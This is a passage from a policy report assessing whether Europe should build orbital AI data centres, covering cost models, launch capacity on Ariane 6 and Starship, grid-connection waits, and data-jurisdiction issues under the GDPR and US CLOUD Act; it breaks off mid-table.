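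Electricity is a small share of the cost of an AI data centre because the chips are so expensive. The research organization Epoch AI puts the full cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $8.5 million per megawatt per year. Electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour would be about an eighth of that. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's 72-GPU rack costs $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for the infrastructure around it, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). If chips became much cheaper, electricity would be a larger share of the cost on the ground, but so would the satellite and launch in orbit.

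### The model from ESPI and Munich

ESPI published a detailed European cost model in November 2025, as an annex to its report on data centres in space. Alessandro Golkar, Lara Schuberth and Minas Cholevas of the Technical University of Munich (TUM) developed it. They priced one gigawatt of computing for AI training as either 96 large stations maintained by robots or 6,700 small satellites discarded when their chips fail.

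The model assumes that Starship, the reusable rocket SpaceX is still developing, can carry 87.5 tonnes to a sun-synchronous orbit for $10 million, or $114 per kg. It also assumes that chips cost the same as on the ground but last only two years in orbit. The text gives an electricity price of $0.010 per kilowatt-hour, but this is apparently a misprint, since the cost tables imply $0.10.

The results are simple formulas. For P megawatts over t years, the cost in millions of dollars is:

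- On the ground: 28.8P + 9.0Pt
- Large stations: 30.6P + 11.4Pt
- Small satellites: 55.1P + 28.3Pt

| One gigawatt | To build | Per year | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | $28.8 billion | $9.0 billion | $74 billion |
| Large stations | $30.6 billion | $11.4 billion | $88 billion |
| Small satellites | $55.1 billion | $28.3 billion | $197 billion |

In the model, the stations cost 19% more than computing on the ground. A detailed table in the same annex lists a higher running cost for the stations, which would raise the difference to 27%. The model's ground total is about twice Forethought's, mainly because it includes the full cost of the building in the first five years and spending on replacement chips from the start.

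The result depends heavily on chip life, since the stations cost less than computing on the ground only if chips last more than three years. Companies told the researchers to expect about five years, but the researchers found no peer-reviewed evidence for that and kept their assumption of two. This assumption raises the cost of the small satellites most, because the operator has to replace the entire satellite every two years. The figures in the annex imply that if everything lasted five years, the small satellites would cost about one and a half times as much as computing on the ground, instead of 2.7 times.

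The model may also overestimate the weight or bulk of small satellites. Its launch cost of $12.16 million per megawatt would, at $114 per kg, pay for launching 107 kg per kilowatt, while SpaceX's target is 14 kg per kilowatt.

The model's assumptions are far too favourable to the large stations. It assumes that maintenance costs $2.64 million per megawatt per year on the ground but only $20,000 in orbit, where untested robots would do the work. If the robots cost as much as human technicians, the stations would lose their advantage even with chips that last five years. The model also assumes that the power system costs only $250,000 per megawatt, which is closer to the price of ordinary solar panels than to that of equipment built for space.

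The launch price is optimistic too. ESPI's figure of $10 million per flight assumes that SpaceX reuses each Starship five times. Forethought estimates that a Starship costs $90 million to build and at least a few million to fly. Spreading the construction cost over so few flights would put the price at about $20 million per flight, or $230 per kg.

ESPI's report is inconsistent about how cheap launch has to be. The main text says that many in the field see $400 per kg as the point where orbital data centres become viable, and refers to the annex for details. The annex gives a figure of less than $150 per kg, which comes from the model.

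The researchers acknowledge that they gave no margins of error and assumed that investors would finance an orbital data centre as cheaply as one on the ground. That assumption matters because repaying a five-year loan costs 29% more per year at 15% interest than at 5%, and this difference is larger than the whole cost gap between the stations and data centres on the ground.

### Estimates from 2026

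Later estimates mostly consider constellations of small satellites, the design that SpaceX has chosen.

| Estimate | Assumptions | Cost compared with the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Filotico and colleagues | $1,000 per kg, satellites at $25,000 per kilowatt | 2.7 times |
| BCG, today | $1,500 per kg | 2.5 to 3 times |
| BCG, in five to ten years | Launch 67% cheaper, satellites half the weight | 1.5 to 1.8 times |
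| BCG, most favourable | Full Starship economics, larger satellites | 1.1 to 1.2 times |
| Forethought, conservative | $250 per kg | 1.3 times |
| Forethought, median | $100 per kg | 0.93 times |
| Forethought, optimistic | $50 per kg, much lighter computers | 0.81 times |

Vale also reports that computing in orbit would cost about three times as much as on the ground, but that figure comes from a model on Andrew McCalip's personal website, not from the Parliament's research.

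Some of these organizations have an interest in the subject, though none sells orbital data centres. Novaspace advises space companies and would probably get more work if the industry grew, so its sceptical result is more convincing than an enthusiastic one would have been. BCG sells advice to companies, investors and governments, and recommends that all three prepare for orbital computing. ESPI paid for its own study, but its purpose is to advise on European space policy, and it recommends a large European programme. Its interviewees included the heads of Starcloud and Edge Aerospace. Forethought, which reached the most favourable result, has the least obvious commercial interest. It is mainly interested in how orbital computing would affect AI governance.

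Forethought reaches its result mainly by assuming a very cheap satellite. Its median case leaves $9,400 per kilowatt, after the cost of the chips, for the satellite, the launch and the allowance for failures. Filotico and colleagues expect the satellite alone to cost $10,000 per kilowatt even in the distant future. Forethought could be right if SpaceX makes AI satellites as cheaply as consumer electronics, but no manufacturer has come close to that yet.

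BCG is more pessimistic for another reason, the cost of chips. It estimates that one megawatt in orbit costs $660 million to $750 million over 20 years, and that chips account for about half. The chips alone would cost more than a complete ground data centre, which costs $230 million to $300 million. BCG does not explain why chips cost so much more in orbit, but a likely cause is that when a satellite fails, all its working chips are lost too. Launch is only about a fifth of BCG's total, so even free launch would leave orbit at least twice as expensive as the ground.

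Edge computing does not have to match these ground prices, and it needs very little power. Even at ten times the price per kilowatt in the first table, a 100-watt computer would cost about $100,000, which is affordable on a satellite worth millions. Filotico and colleagues expect orbital computing for defence and Earth observation to become commercially feasible well before large orbital AI data centres.

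### What else has to get cheaper

Turyshev expresses the problem as a condition that an orbital data centre has to meet:

(L + B) × m + C<sub>link</sub> + C<sub>ops</sub> ≤ C<sub>ground</sub>

L is the launch price per kg, B is the cost of building the satellite per kg, and m is its weight per kilowatt. The next two terms are the costs of ground links and operation per kilowatt. The right side is the cost of a ground data centre's building, power supply and cooling, which Turyshev puts at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. Neither side includes the cost of the chips.

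If a satellite weighs 40 kg per kilowatt, launch and construction can cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kg in total for orbit to compete with computing on the ground, even if communication links and operation were free. The list price of a Falcon 9 launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that limit. Halving the satellite's weight per kilowatt would save as much as halving both the launch and construction prices per kg, since both costs scale with weight.

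The Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* identifies three changes that have to happen together. Launch has to fall from $1,400 to $200 per kg, satellite hardware has to fall from $22 to $11 per watt, and each kilogram has to supply 80 watts instead of 40. At today's figures, the satellite and launch cost $57,000 per kilowatt. If only the launch price falls, the total is still $27,000. With all three changes it is $13,500, slightly more than the $12,000 cost of everything except chips in Forethought's ground data centre.

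Satellite failures and ageing chips also raise the cost of computing in orbit. Turyshev calculates that each unit of computing costs 27% more over a five-year mission if 10% of satellites fail each year. If ground computers also improve by 20% a year while the satellites keep their original chips, the increase reaches 93%.

Nearly all the favourable estimates depend on Starship. The Space Review reported that SpaceX told investors that large numbers of AI satellites "need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling". When Forethought made its estimate in May 2026, SpaceX had recovered and reused a Starship booster but not the upper stage. Forethought calculates a launch cost of about $228 per kg if SpaceX uses each booster ten times and throws away the upper stage, $93 if it uses both stages ten times, and $51 if it uses both 25 times.

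These are SpaceX's costs, but a European customer would have to pay the price SpaceX charges. Until another company has a comparable rocket, SpaceX has little reason to sell launches at cost, especially to companies that compete with Starmind. Orbital computing could therefore become profitable for SpaceX years before it does for a European company that launches on its rockets.

### The wait for a grid connection

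The best counterargument to these figures is that Europe has enough electricity but too few grid connections. A developer may have the money, the chips and a contract for wind power and still be unable to connect to the grid. An idle chip loses value every month, so paying extra for a satellite could make sense if it starts operating years earlier than a data centre on the ground. SpaceX makes the same argument for Starmind.

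The waits for power are long enough to make the argument worth taking seriously. Forethought reports queues of up to five years in many parts of the US. Developers in Europe's most crowded markets, such as Frankfurt, Amsterdam and Dublin, often cite waits of seven to ten years. At that pace, a developer who joined a queue there now would get power between 2033 and 2036.

SpaceX could have computing in orbit before those dates if it starts deploying thousands of satellites in late 2027, as planned. Even in Forethought's slow scenario, about four gigawatts of computing reaches orbit during 2031. The European plans are less helpful. Thales Alenia Space and Cisco promise a first capability by 2030 but have not announced its size. The manager of ASCEND did not expect that system before 2036, by which time even the slowest of these connections should be ready.

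Moving computing to orbit early is also expensive. According to The Next Web, Google's analysis suggests launch prices may fall below $200 per kg by the mid-2030s. If that is right, orbital computing will become affordable at about the time developers now in the queue get their grid connections. Until then, a customer in a hurry would pay close to the prices in the first column of the table.

That customer also has other ways to avoid the queue. Forethought estimates that a data centre with its own power supply costs $36,800 per kilowatt over five years with solar panels and gas, or $42,500 with solar panels and enough batteries to run without gas. Musk's company xAI opened its data centre in Memphis in 122 days, with gas turbines on site. This would be harder in Europe, because gas costs more than in the US, burning it conflicts with climate targets, and northern Europe gets little sun in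 winter. But the pressure on the grid varies widely within Europe. Vale notes that data centres use about 2% of the EU's electricity but more than 20% of Ireland's. A developer willing to put chips in orbit should also be willing to put them in northern Sweden or Spain, if a connection is available there sooner.

The argument for orbit gets stronger if the price cuts happen. An orbital data centre would then cost $46,700 per kilowatt, only 10% more than an off-grid one on the ground with solar panels and batteries, and an operator might willingly pay the difference to avoid years of planning disputes.

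Orbit would still have to supply enough computing to matter. Europe's data centres use about 6 gigawatts on average. If that grows by 12% a year, the global rate Vale gives, Europe will need about 0.7 gigawatts more each year. Forethought estimates that the 145 Starship launches US regulators currently allow each year could put about half a gigawatt into orbit, for all customers worldwide. At today's prices, one gigawatt in orbit would cost about $67 billion more over five years than one on the ground. That money could pay for many power lines and substations.

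## Could Europe launch it?

Europe could launch a small orbital data centre today, but not one as large as the biggest data centres on the ground. Its largest rocket, Ariane 6, flies only a few times a year and would need many decades to launch one gigawatt of computing. SpaceX could launch that much far sooner if its new rocket, Starship, works as intended, but SpaceX also plans to sell computing from orbit.

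### What Ariane 6 and Vega C can carry

*Ariane 6*, a page by the French space agency CNES, lists the rocket's capacity to low Earth orbit as more than 20 tonnes for the four-booster version, Ariane 64, and more than 10 tonnes for the two-booster version, Ariane 62. Larger boosters should raise Ariane 64's capacity to about 22.5 tonnes, according to *Evaluating launcher options for Europe in a world of Starship*, a 2026 study from the German space agency DLR by Sippel, Wilken and colleagues.

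A rocket can carry less to the sun-synchronous orbits that suit orbital data centres than to low orbits nearer the equator, partly because it gets no help from the Earth's rotation when it flies over the poles. Ariane 62 can carry up to 7 tonnes to sun-synchronous orbit. If Ariane 64 loses the same share of its capacity, it can carry about 14 tonnes.

Vega C, a smaller rocket made by the Italian company Avio, lifts about 2.3 tonnes to a polar orbit. It launched two European environmental satellites in September 2026. Even ten Vega C flights a year would add less capacity than two extra Ariane 64 flights.

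Arianespace, which sells Ariane launches, had expected to fly Ariane 6 seven or eight times in 2026, up from four in 2025, according to SpaceNews' *First Ariane 64 launches Amazon Leo satellites* (2026). A fault in a turbopump, which feeds propellant to the engine, cut that to six, according to SatNews' *Ariane 6 Turbopump Anomaly Delays Launch Cadence* (2026). The fifth, on 24 November, was the rocket's tenth flight. Parsonson (2026), in *Arianespace Completes 10th Ariane 6 Flight With Next Expected on 17 December*, expects the sixth to be the last this year. The planned rate is 11 a year, according to CNES.

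Other customers have already booked much of this capacity. Amazon bought 18 launches for Leo, its satellite broadband network, and the flight in April was the second, according to ArianeGroup's *Arianespace successfully launches another 32 Amazon Leo satellites with Ariane 6* (2026). Ariane 6 flew only three more times by early December, so at least 13 of Amazon's launches remained. They would fill more than two years at the 2026 rate, or a little over one year at the planned rate. Amazon is unlikely to give them up, because the American Vulcan rocket, which was to carry nearly half of its constellation, failed on 15 November. European governments also need Ariane 6 for navigation and scientific satellites.

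### One gigawatt on Ariane 6

Vale estimates that a one-gigawatt orbital data centre could weigh more than 10,000 tonnes, over three times the total mass the world launched in 2025. Most other estimates are higher. The reference design in Harper's *The $200/kg Threshold* (2026) weighs 41.4 tonnes per megawatt, about twice BCG's figure and three times SpaceX's target.

The table assumes that every flight is an Ariane 64 with 20 tonnes on board and that Europe launches nothing else.

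| Weight estimate | Weight of 1 GW | Flights | Years at 6 flights a year | Years at 11 flights a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vale's minimum | 10,000 t | 500 | 83 | 45 |
| SpaceX's design target | 14,000 t | 700 | 117 | 64 |
| BCG | 20,000 t | 1,000 | 167 | 91 |
| Harper's reference design | 41,400 t | 2,070 | 345 | 188 |

All these figures would be 43% higher if each flight carried 14 tonnes to a sun-synchronous orbit. Bain's *Orbital data centers beyond the grid* estimates that one gigawatt would need roughly 1,000 launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9. Falcon 9 carries about 17 tonnes when SpaceX recovers the booster, so Bain's estimate implies a weight close to BCG's.

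At eleven Ariane 6 flights a year, Europe would never finish a one-gigawatt data centre in orbit. The satellites last about five years, so after that each new launch would only replace old ones. In five years, Ariane 6 could put 1,100 tonnes into orbit if every flight were used for the data centre. At BCG's figure for weight per megawatt, that is enough for 55 megawatts of computing, about a twentieth of a gigawatt.

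Ariane 6 could, however, launch a demonstration. At BCG's figure for weight per kilowatt, one Ariane 64 could carry about 700 kilowatts of computing to a sun-synchronous orbit. That is hundreds of times the combined power of all the AI chips that Starcloud and Google have flown. If Thales Alenia Space and Cisco want only a few satellites by 2030, Ariane 6 can launch them. Edge-computing satellites are even smaller and can share a rocket with others.

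### What SpaceX can launch

SpaceX launched its 80th Starlink mission of 2026 on 5 September, according to Spaceflight Now (2026). It has launched about one every three days, in addition to its flights for other customers. At this pace, the Starlink missions could carry about 2,000 tonnes in a year, while six Ariane 64 flights could carry 120 tonnes. But even SpaceX would need more than eight years for Bain's 1,000 Falcon 9 launches, so its plans for Starmind depend on Starship.

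SpaceX says the newest version of Starship can carry up to 100 tonnes and still return both stages for reuse. Sippel and colleagues modelled the rocket from the data SpaceX broadcast during its test flights and also estimated about 100 tonnes. No operational flight has confirmed this figure yet.

Starship's record is short. Several early tests ended in explosions, and a fault after engine ignition stopped a launch attempt in July 2026. In August, SpaceX was preparing for Starship's first deployment of working Starlink satellites into orbit, according to AIAA's *SpaceX Set to Begin Starship Orbital Missions with Next Flight* (2026). Canales counts two Starship flights to orbit by 1 December.

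Canales also calculates that US authorities have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year, the same number Forethought uses. This total is the sum of the limits in environmental reviews for three sites: 25 launches at SpaceX's base in Texas, 44 at Kennedy Space Center and 76 at Cape Canaveral. At 100 tonnes each, these launches could carry 14,500 tonnes a year, 66 times what Ariane 6 could carry at its planned rate.

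Even that would be far too little for a million satellites. If each weighs two tonnes, 145 launches could carry 7,250 a year. SpaceX's licence requires it to have 100,000 working by November 2035. To meet that deadline, it would have to launch about 12,500 a year from late 2027, which would take 250 flights a year. In the last two years before the final deadline, it would need 5,000 flights a year, or almost 14 a day. These figures exclude replacements for satellites that fail or wear out.

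Regulators can change the launch limits, and have already raised the one in Texas from 5 to 25. SpaceX told investors that its goal of 100 gigawatts a year "will require thousands of launches per year", so it evidently expects to ask for higher limits. For the next few years, though, SpaceX will be limited more by how quickly it can turn a rocket that has reached orbit twice into one that flies every few days.

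### Europe's plans for reusable rockets

ESA began studying a rocket of Starship's size before Starmind existed. It called for proposals for the study, named PROTEIN, in 2022 and gave contracts to ArianeGroup and Rocket Factory Augsburg, a German start-up, in March 2023. The rocket was to carry up to 10,000 tonnes a year at no more than €280 per kg. ESA gave the companies two possible uses for it, an orbital data centre and a solar power station in space, according to ESA's *Super heavy-lift, frequent flights to space for Europe* (2024).

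Both companies said they could roughly meet the target. European Spaceflight's *ESA Releases Findings of Super Heavy-Lift Rocket Studies* lists two ArianeGroup designs, each able to carry 100 tonnes at €280 per kg. Rocket Factory Augsburg proposed one rocket for 100 tonnes at €200 per kg and another for 115 tonnes at €285 per kg. These prices depend on frequent reuse. ArianeGroup assumed up to 50 flights for its reusable stages, and Rocket Factory Augsburg assumed it could reuse each vehicle 32 times.

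ESA concluded that Europe could develop such a rocket within a decade "in principle", if it started at once. Europe mainly lacked a powerful staged-combustion engine, which gets more thrust from its fuel by sending the gas that drives its pumps through the main combustion chamber. Manufacturers would also need new factories or transport routes, because a rocket more than four metres wide does not fit under European road bridges.

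Sippel and colleagues are much less optimistic. They estimate that launching on Europe's best heavy rockets would cost about €700 to €1,000 per kg, 2.5 to 3.5 times ESA's target. Developing a fully reusable rocket of this size would cost more than €40 billion, nearly twice what ESA's members pledged in November 2025 for all the agency's work over three years. They expect partly reusable heavy rockets no earlier than the second half of the 2030s. A fully reusable one that lifts more than 20 tonnes would not fly before the end of the 2040s, and one as large as Starship would take at least 25 years.

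They estimate costs with formulas based on the weight and type of each part, and they warn against relying on the absolute numbers. New manufacturing methods could make the rockets cheaper, but the estimates leave out launch pads and factories. Their dates fit Europe's record better than ESA's dates do. Ariane 6 throws away every stage and uses engines with a long history, yet it took nearly ten years to develop, from approval by ESA's members in December 2014 to its first flight in July 2024.

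Since PROTEIN, Europe has funded smaller steps.

| Programme | Purpose | Public money | Latest public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | Business plan for a reusable rocket that lifts up to 60 tonnes | Up to €8 million | ESA prepared to invite bids in December 2024 |
| THRUST! | Powerful engines for reusable rockets | – | ESA awarded two contracts in October 2024 |
| ReFEx | Test flight of a winged stage that steers itself back | – | Launch delayed to May 2027 |
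| European Launcher Challenge | Small and medium rockets from private companies | About €900 million | Rocket Factory Augsburg signed its contract in August 2026 |

Pathfinder is the direct successor to PROTEIN. In *Pathfinder activity to pave the way for European very heavy reusable rocket* (2024), ESA asks what such a rocket would cost, who would use it, and how governments and companies could share the risk. Pathfinder's budget is enough for a detailed plan, but is a five-thousandth of the development cost Sippel and colleagues expect.

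*Launch of DLR's Reusable Rocket Stage Demonstrator Slips to May 2027* (Parsonson, 2026) reported the latest delay to DLR's ReFEx experiment on 6 December. ArianeGroup's Themis is a test vehicle for the other common recovery method, in which the first stage lands upright as Falcon 9's does. Even if both succeed, they will only show how to recover a stage. SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in 2015, and much of its advantage comes from learning since then to reuse boosters quickly and cheaply.

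The European Launcher Challenge offers each company up to €169 million, but it serves a different market from large orbital data centres. Rocket Factory Augsburg (2026) describes RFA One, which it will develop under its contract, as part of Europe's small- and medium-class fleet. The rocket should carry a little over a tonne. It could launch a satellite that processes its own images, but a gigawatt data centre would take many thousands of flights.

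A European crew launch system may compete with a heavy cargo rocket for money. At a meeting in Rome on 15 December, ESA plans to ask ministers for €100 million to prepare the crew system, which is provisionally expected to cost €9 billion in total. Parsonson (2026) reports in *European Crew Launch Capability Could Require Second Ariane 6 Launch Pad* that ESA might have to build another pad if it chose Ariane 6 to launch crews. A second pad could also help Ariane 6 fly more often, but Europe would still have to build a new rocket for every flight.

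### Buying launches from a competitor

A European company that wants a large orbital data centre before the 2040s will probably have to launch it on an American rocket. Many of SpaceX's competitors already buy launches from it. Amazon opposed Starmind at the FCC and is building a rival to Starlink, yet it has booked Falcon 9 flights. Google launched its prototype on a Falcon 9. The EU put Galileo navigation satellites on Falcon 9 in 2024, when Ariane 6 was late.

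These examples show that SpaceX will launch competitors' satellites while it has rockets to spare, but it may have no spare Starship flights. If SpaceX can fly Starship only 145 times a year and wants every flight for Starmind, each flight it sells to a European rival delays about 50 of its own satellites. That gives SpaceX another reason to charge far more than its costs. Forethought raises a related concern about concentrated power, because the cheapest way to put computing in orbit probably depends on one launch company that also develops advanced AI.

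Blue Origin gives Europe another supplier, but it also plans its own orbital data centres, and its launch limit is much lower than SpaceX's. Two American suppliers would still give a buyer more bargaining power than one.

How much the launch price matters depends mostly on the size of the project. If Ariane 6 cost €2,000 more per kg than Falcon 9, launching a two-tonne demonstration satellite on it would cost an extra €4 million, which a government might gladly pay to keep sensitive equipment on European soil until launch. For a one-gigawatt system weighing 20,000 tonnes, the extra cost would be €40 billion, as much as Sippel and colleagues' minimum for developing a new rocket.

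It makes sense to launch small systems on Ariane 6 when security matters and on the cheapest rocket otherwise. Europe would learn whether the computers last and whether customers want them, without waiting 20 years for a heavy rocket. A large system is riskier to launch with SpaceX because its owner would need replacement satellites every few years. If SpaceX later raised its prices or had no room on its rockets, the system would shrink as its satellites wore out.

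### Would data centres pay for a European rocket?

Supporters of a European heavy rocket have long had trouble naming enough customers for it. A reusable rocket costs more to develop than an expendable one and pays off only if it flies often. Thales Alenia Space suggested in 2024 that orbital data centres could justify the investment. Based on BCG's figure for satellite weight, keeping one gigawatt of data centres in orbit would take 4,000 tonnes of new satellites a year, about 18 times what Ariane 6 could carry at its planned launch rate.

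That would make a large difference to the development cost per kilogram. The table spreads €40 billion over 20 years of launches, without interest.

| Weight launched each year | Development cost per kg |
|---|---|
| 220 t (Ariane 6 at its planned rate) | €9,100 |
| 4,000 t (replacements for one gigawatt) | €500 |
| 10,000 t (PROTEIN's target) | €200 |

But the data centres would be customers only if launch were already cheap. Even if governments paid the entire development cost, launching the 20 kg needed for each kilowatt would cost €14,000 at €700 per kg. A ground data centre costs roughly $12,000 per kilowatt for everything except the chips, so orbit would be more expensive even before adding the cost of the satellite. ESA's target price would leave some room for that cost. The argument therefore holds only if Europe reaches a price well below DLR's estimate and taxpayers don't expect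 their €40 billion back.

A European rocket would also have to compete with Starship. If SpaceX offered launches at $200 per kg, a private operator would have no commercial reason to pay €280 per kg for a European launch. Governments could pay the difference or require operators to use European rockets, but public money would then create the demand that was supposed to justify the public investment. *Building a European Competitive Edge in Space* (Des Dorides, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) finds that Europe's space sector already depends heavily on public customers.

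Europe may be able to justify a smaller reusable rocket without orbital data centres. According to EMSNow, an electronics industry news site, a series of DLR studies called ENTRAIN disputes the common view that reuse cannot pay at fewer than ten flights a year. Governments could check whether the launches they already expect to buy for navigation, defence and science would be enough to make the rocket worth building.

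## Would it make Europe less dependent on others?

A European orbital data centre could make Europe less dependent on others for processing data from its own satellites, which would benefit armed forces the most. It would change little for ordinary cloud computing and AI. Europe depends on American cloud companies and American chips for these, and a European satellite would probably carry the same chips.

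### The argument for a European system

Supporters argue that Europe, which already relies on American companies for its cloud computing, will become more dependent as some of that computing moves to orbit, where American or Chinese companies will control it. They conclude that Europe needs orbital data centres of its own. ESPI wrote in November 2025 that a sovereign European capacity in orbit "is not optional; it is essential".

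The concern about dependence is sound, because American companies clearly dominate the European cloud market. ESPI estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have over 70% of it, though ESPI took the figure from a trade website, and sales don't show where governments keep their most sensitive data.

Moving data centres to orbit could also make Europe more dependent. A German company that rents computing from Amazon today will often get servers in Frankfurt. Amazon owns them, but a German court can send inspectors to the building and the government could take it over in an emergency, neither of which would be possible with a satellite 600 km up.

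The conclusion is much weaker. ESPI argues that security depends on who controls the infrastructure as well as on where the data are. By that reasoning, a European-owned data centre in Spain would do as well as one in orbit, and at today's prices it would cost little more than a third as much. ESPI has made a good case for European ownership of data centres, but orbit helps only with work that a data centre on the ground can't do. EU Space's *Orbital Data Centres workshop looks into the prospects of sovereign computing* reports that Zuzana Mazanova, who heads the European Commission's unit for the single market in space, asked at the May 2026 workshop which problems are genuinely best addressed in orbit.

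### How much computing would move

The argument also assumes that a lot of computing will move into orbit. Forethought estimates that Starship could put half a gigawatt into orbit each year with the launches currently allowed. If satellites lasted five years, the total in orbit would level off at 2.5 gigawatts. Data centres use 1.5% of the world's electricity by Vale's figure, which is about 50 gigawatts on average. Orbit would therefore have about 5% of today's total, and a smaller share as that total grows.

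In Forethought's slow scenario, the computing capacity added in orbit reaches four gigawatts a year in 2031. At that rate, orbit would have 20 gigawatts by the end of 2035, or about 14% of the world total if data centres keep growing by 12% a year. This would be a very large business for SpaceX, but European customers could still choose from the other 86%. The price of computing on the ground would also limit what SpaceX could charge, since a chatbot company can move back to the ground if orbit becomes too expensive.

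Satellite data are different because they start in orbit. EU Space reports that it can take up to 24 hours after a satellite takes an image before an analyst can use it. The amount of data is also growing. ESPI expects ROSE-L, a planned radar satellite in the EU's Copernicus programme, to produce five times as much data as the programme's existing Sentinel-1 radar mission. If Europe had to send those data through an American computing network to get results in minutes, it would have a new dependence. Processors on Europe's own satellites or a small European data centre in orbit would remove that dependence, but a data centre in Spain would not.

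Some supporters accept all this and still want Europe to start now, as insurance in case orbital computing becomes cheap. Keith Sequeira of the European Innovation Council, which funds start-ups for the EU, told the May workshop that the EU has too often waited to see what others do before acting. That is a good reason to pay for demonstrations but not to build a large system, especially as speakers at the same workshop thought full deployment was at least decades away.

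### Whose law applies on a satellite

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it, much as a ship is subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies. The law of the country below doesn't apply to a satellite passing overhead, because no country can claim territory in space. *In orbit* (Lupi and de Sá e Frade, 2026) explains that the country of registration therefore determines the first layer of rules, including those on licensing, cybersecurity and data protection.

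Launching a European satellite on an American rocket doesn't by itself put the satellite under American jurisdiction. Jurisdiction belongs to the country that registers the satellite, and only a "launching state" can do that. This means a country that launches the satellite, buys the launch, or has its territory or launch site used for it. If a French company bought a Falcon 9 launch from Florida, France and the United States would both normally be launching states. They would have to agree which of them registered the satellite, and it could be France.

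However, the treaty does not mention data, and Vale says orbital data centres are in a legal grey zone. Some lawyers want regulators to recognize a "digital flag state", so that data on a satellite would clearly come under the law of the country that registered the satellite. Governments could have settled part of the question in the new UN Convention against Cybercrime, but it covers crimes on board ships and aircraft and leaves out satellites.

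Assembly in orbit would complicate matters further. On the International Space Station, each partner keeps jurisdiction over the modules it registers. That works for astronauts and equipment because they are in one module at a time, but an AI model could run across modules from three countries at once.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on where the computer is. It covers organizations established in the EU, wherever they process personal data, and foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. If SpaceX ran a chatbot on Starmind for users in Lyon, it would have to comply. Regulators could fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, though they would have to collect the money from its business on the ground, such as Starlink's sales in Europe.

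It is harder to say when data sent to a satellite have left Europe. The GDPR sets extra conditions for transfers to a "third country", meaning one outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which is made up of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Orbit isn't a country, but Lupi and de Sá e Frade say that operators have to consider whether processing on a satellite registered in a third country counts as a transfer. If it does, they may need approved contract terms or one of the law's narrow exceptions, which are hard to apply to automatic processing in real time.

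Under European regulators' guidance, whether an ordinary data transfer counts as leaving Europe depends mainly on where the receiving company is located. The same test would be workable for satellites, with data legally leaving Europe if it were sent to an American operator but not if it were sent to a French one. But no court has ruled on such a case.

The GDPR allows data transfers outside the EU that meet its conditions, contrary to one ESPI interviewee's claim that storing EU data outside the EU is illegal. Some industries have stricter rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, for example, requires a bank's contract with a computing supplier to name the countries or regions where the supplier will process and store data. A satellite in low orbit can pass over dozens of countries in a few hours. ESPI notes that nobody has settled whether a satellite under EU jurisdiction and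 control would count as EU territory.

### Why the CLOUD Act follows the provider

In 2013, US prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails it stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that the warrant did not apply to data stored in Ireland, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress ended the dispute in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are stored.

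Congress made the duty to hand over data depend on who the provider is, not where the server is, because cloud companies move data between countries automatically and prosecutors may not know where a file is on any given day. If the server's location decided the matter, a company could also put its customers' data out of reach by choosing where to build. An American provider therefore has the same duty for a server in orbit as for one in Virginia or Dublin.

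The act is narrower than European critics sometimes suggest. It applies to criminal investigations, and prosecutors generally need a judge's warrant to read stored messages and files, though US intelligence agencies have separate powers.

The US CLOUD Act conflicts with EU law. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement. The EU and the US had no such agreement when ESPI published its report. A company that receives an order under the Act may therefore have to break either American or European law, unless the GDPR gives it another legal ground for handing over the data. The EU's data protection authorities also warned in 2019 that the Act bypasses existing arrangements for cooperation between governments.

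### A hospital's records in orbit

Suppose a hospital in Lyon wants an AI model to search its patients' scans for early signs of cancer, and the cheapest offer comes from an American company with satellites registered in the US.

The GDPR applies because the hospital is in France. The hospital remains responsible for the records and needs a contract that binds the company to protect them. Sending the records to an American company is almost certainly a transfer to a third country. The hospital can make the transfer if both sides sign approved contract terms, or if the company has joined the EU–US data privacy framework, under which the European Commission accepts certified American companies as safe recipients.

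The company also remains subject to the CLOUD Act. If an American prosecutor investigating insurance fraud obtained a warrant for some of the records, the company would have to produce them or fight the order in an American court, and the hospital might never find out.

Encryption would help only with storage. If the hospital just wanted a backup copy in orbit, it could encrypt the records in Lyon and keep the key, so the company would have nothing readable to hand over. But an AI model normally has to work on decrypted scans. Some chips reduce the risk by decrypting data inside a protected area that the operator can't easily inspect, but the hospital then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

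If the company lost the records, the hospital could claim only what its contract and ordinary law allowed. Space law would not help. Lupi and de Sá e Frade point out that the treaties on liability cover physical damage, such as a satellite falling on a house, and were not designed for data breaches or interrupted service.

Now suppose the hospital chooses a French-registered satellite run by a French company, with American chips and routers on board. France has jurisdiction over the satellite, and the records go from one French organization to another, so there is probably no transfer to a third country. The American suppliers don't hold the records, so a warrant served on them wouldn't produce them.

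That protection depends on how the operator runs the system. If the router company monitors the network from the US and can see or copy the data, it may have "control" of the data, and the CLOUD Act could apply. To rule this out, the operator would have to hold all the encryption keys, run the system with its own staff and give suppliers no permanent access. The French operator could also come under US jurisdiction itself if it did enough business in the US.

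Thales, the majority owner of Thales Alenia Space, already does something similar on the ground. Its subsidiary S3NS runs Google's cloud software in French data centres with its own staff. In December 2025, S3NS received France's strictest security certification for cloud services, which includes protection against foreign laws. This shows that a European operator can use American technology without giving the supplier access to the data, although S3NS still needs Google's software updates.

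Even storing records on the French satellite might be unlawful for this hospital. Companies that host health data for French hospitals need a certificate, and its current rules require them to store the data physically within the EEA. Registering a satellite in France gives France jurisdiction over it but doesn't make orbit part of European territory. The French authorities would have to change the rule or interpret it generously before the hospital could store its records there.

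### Who controls each part

The operator's nationality matters most for access to data. To keep a system running for decades, Europe also needs a reliable supply of everything in it.

| Part | Likely supplier | Europe's position |
|---|---|---|
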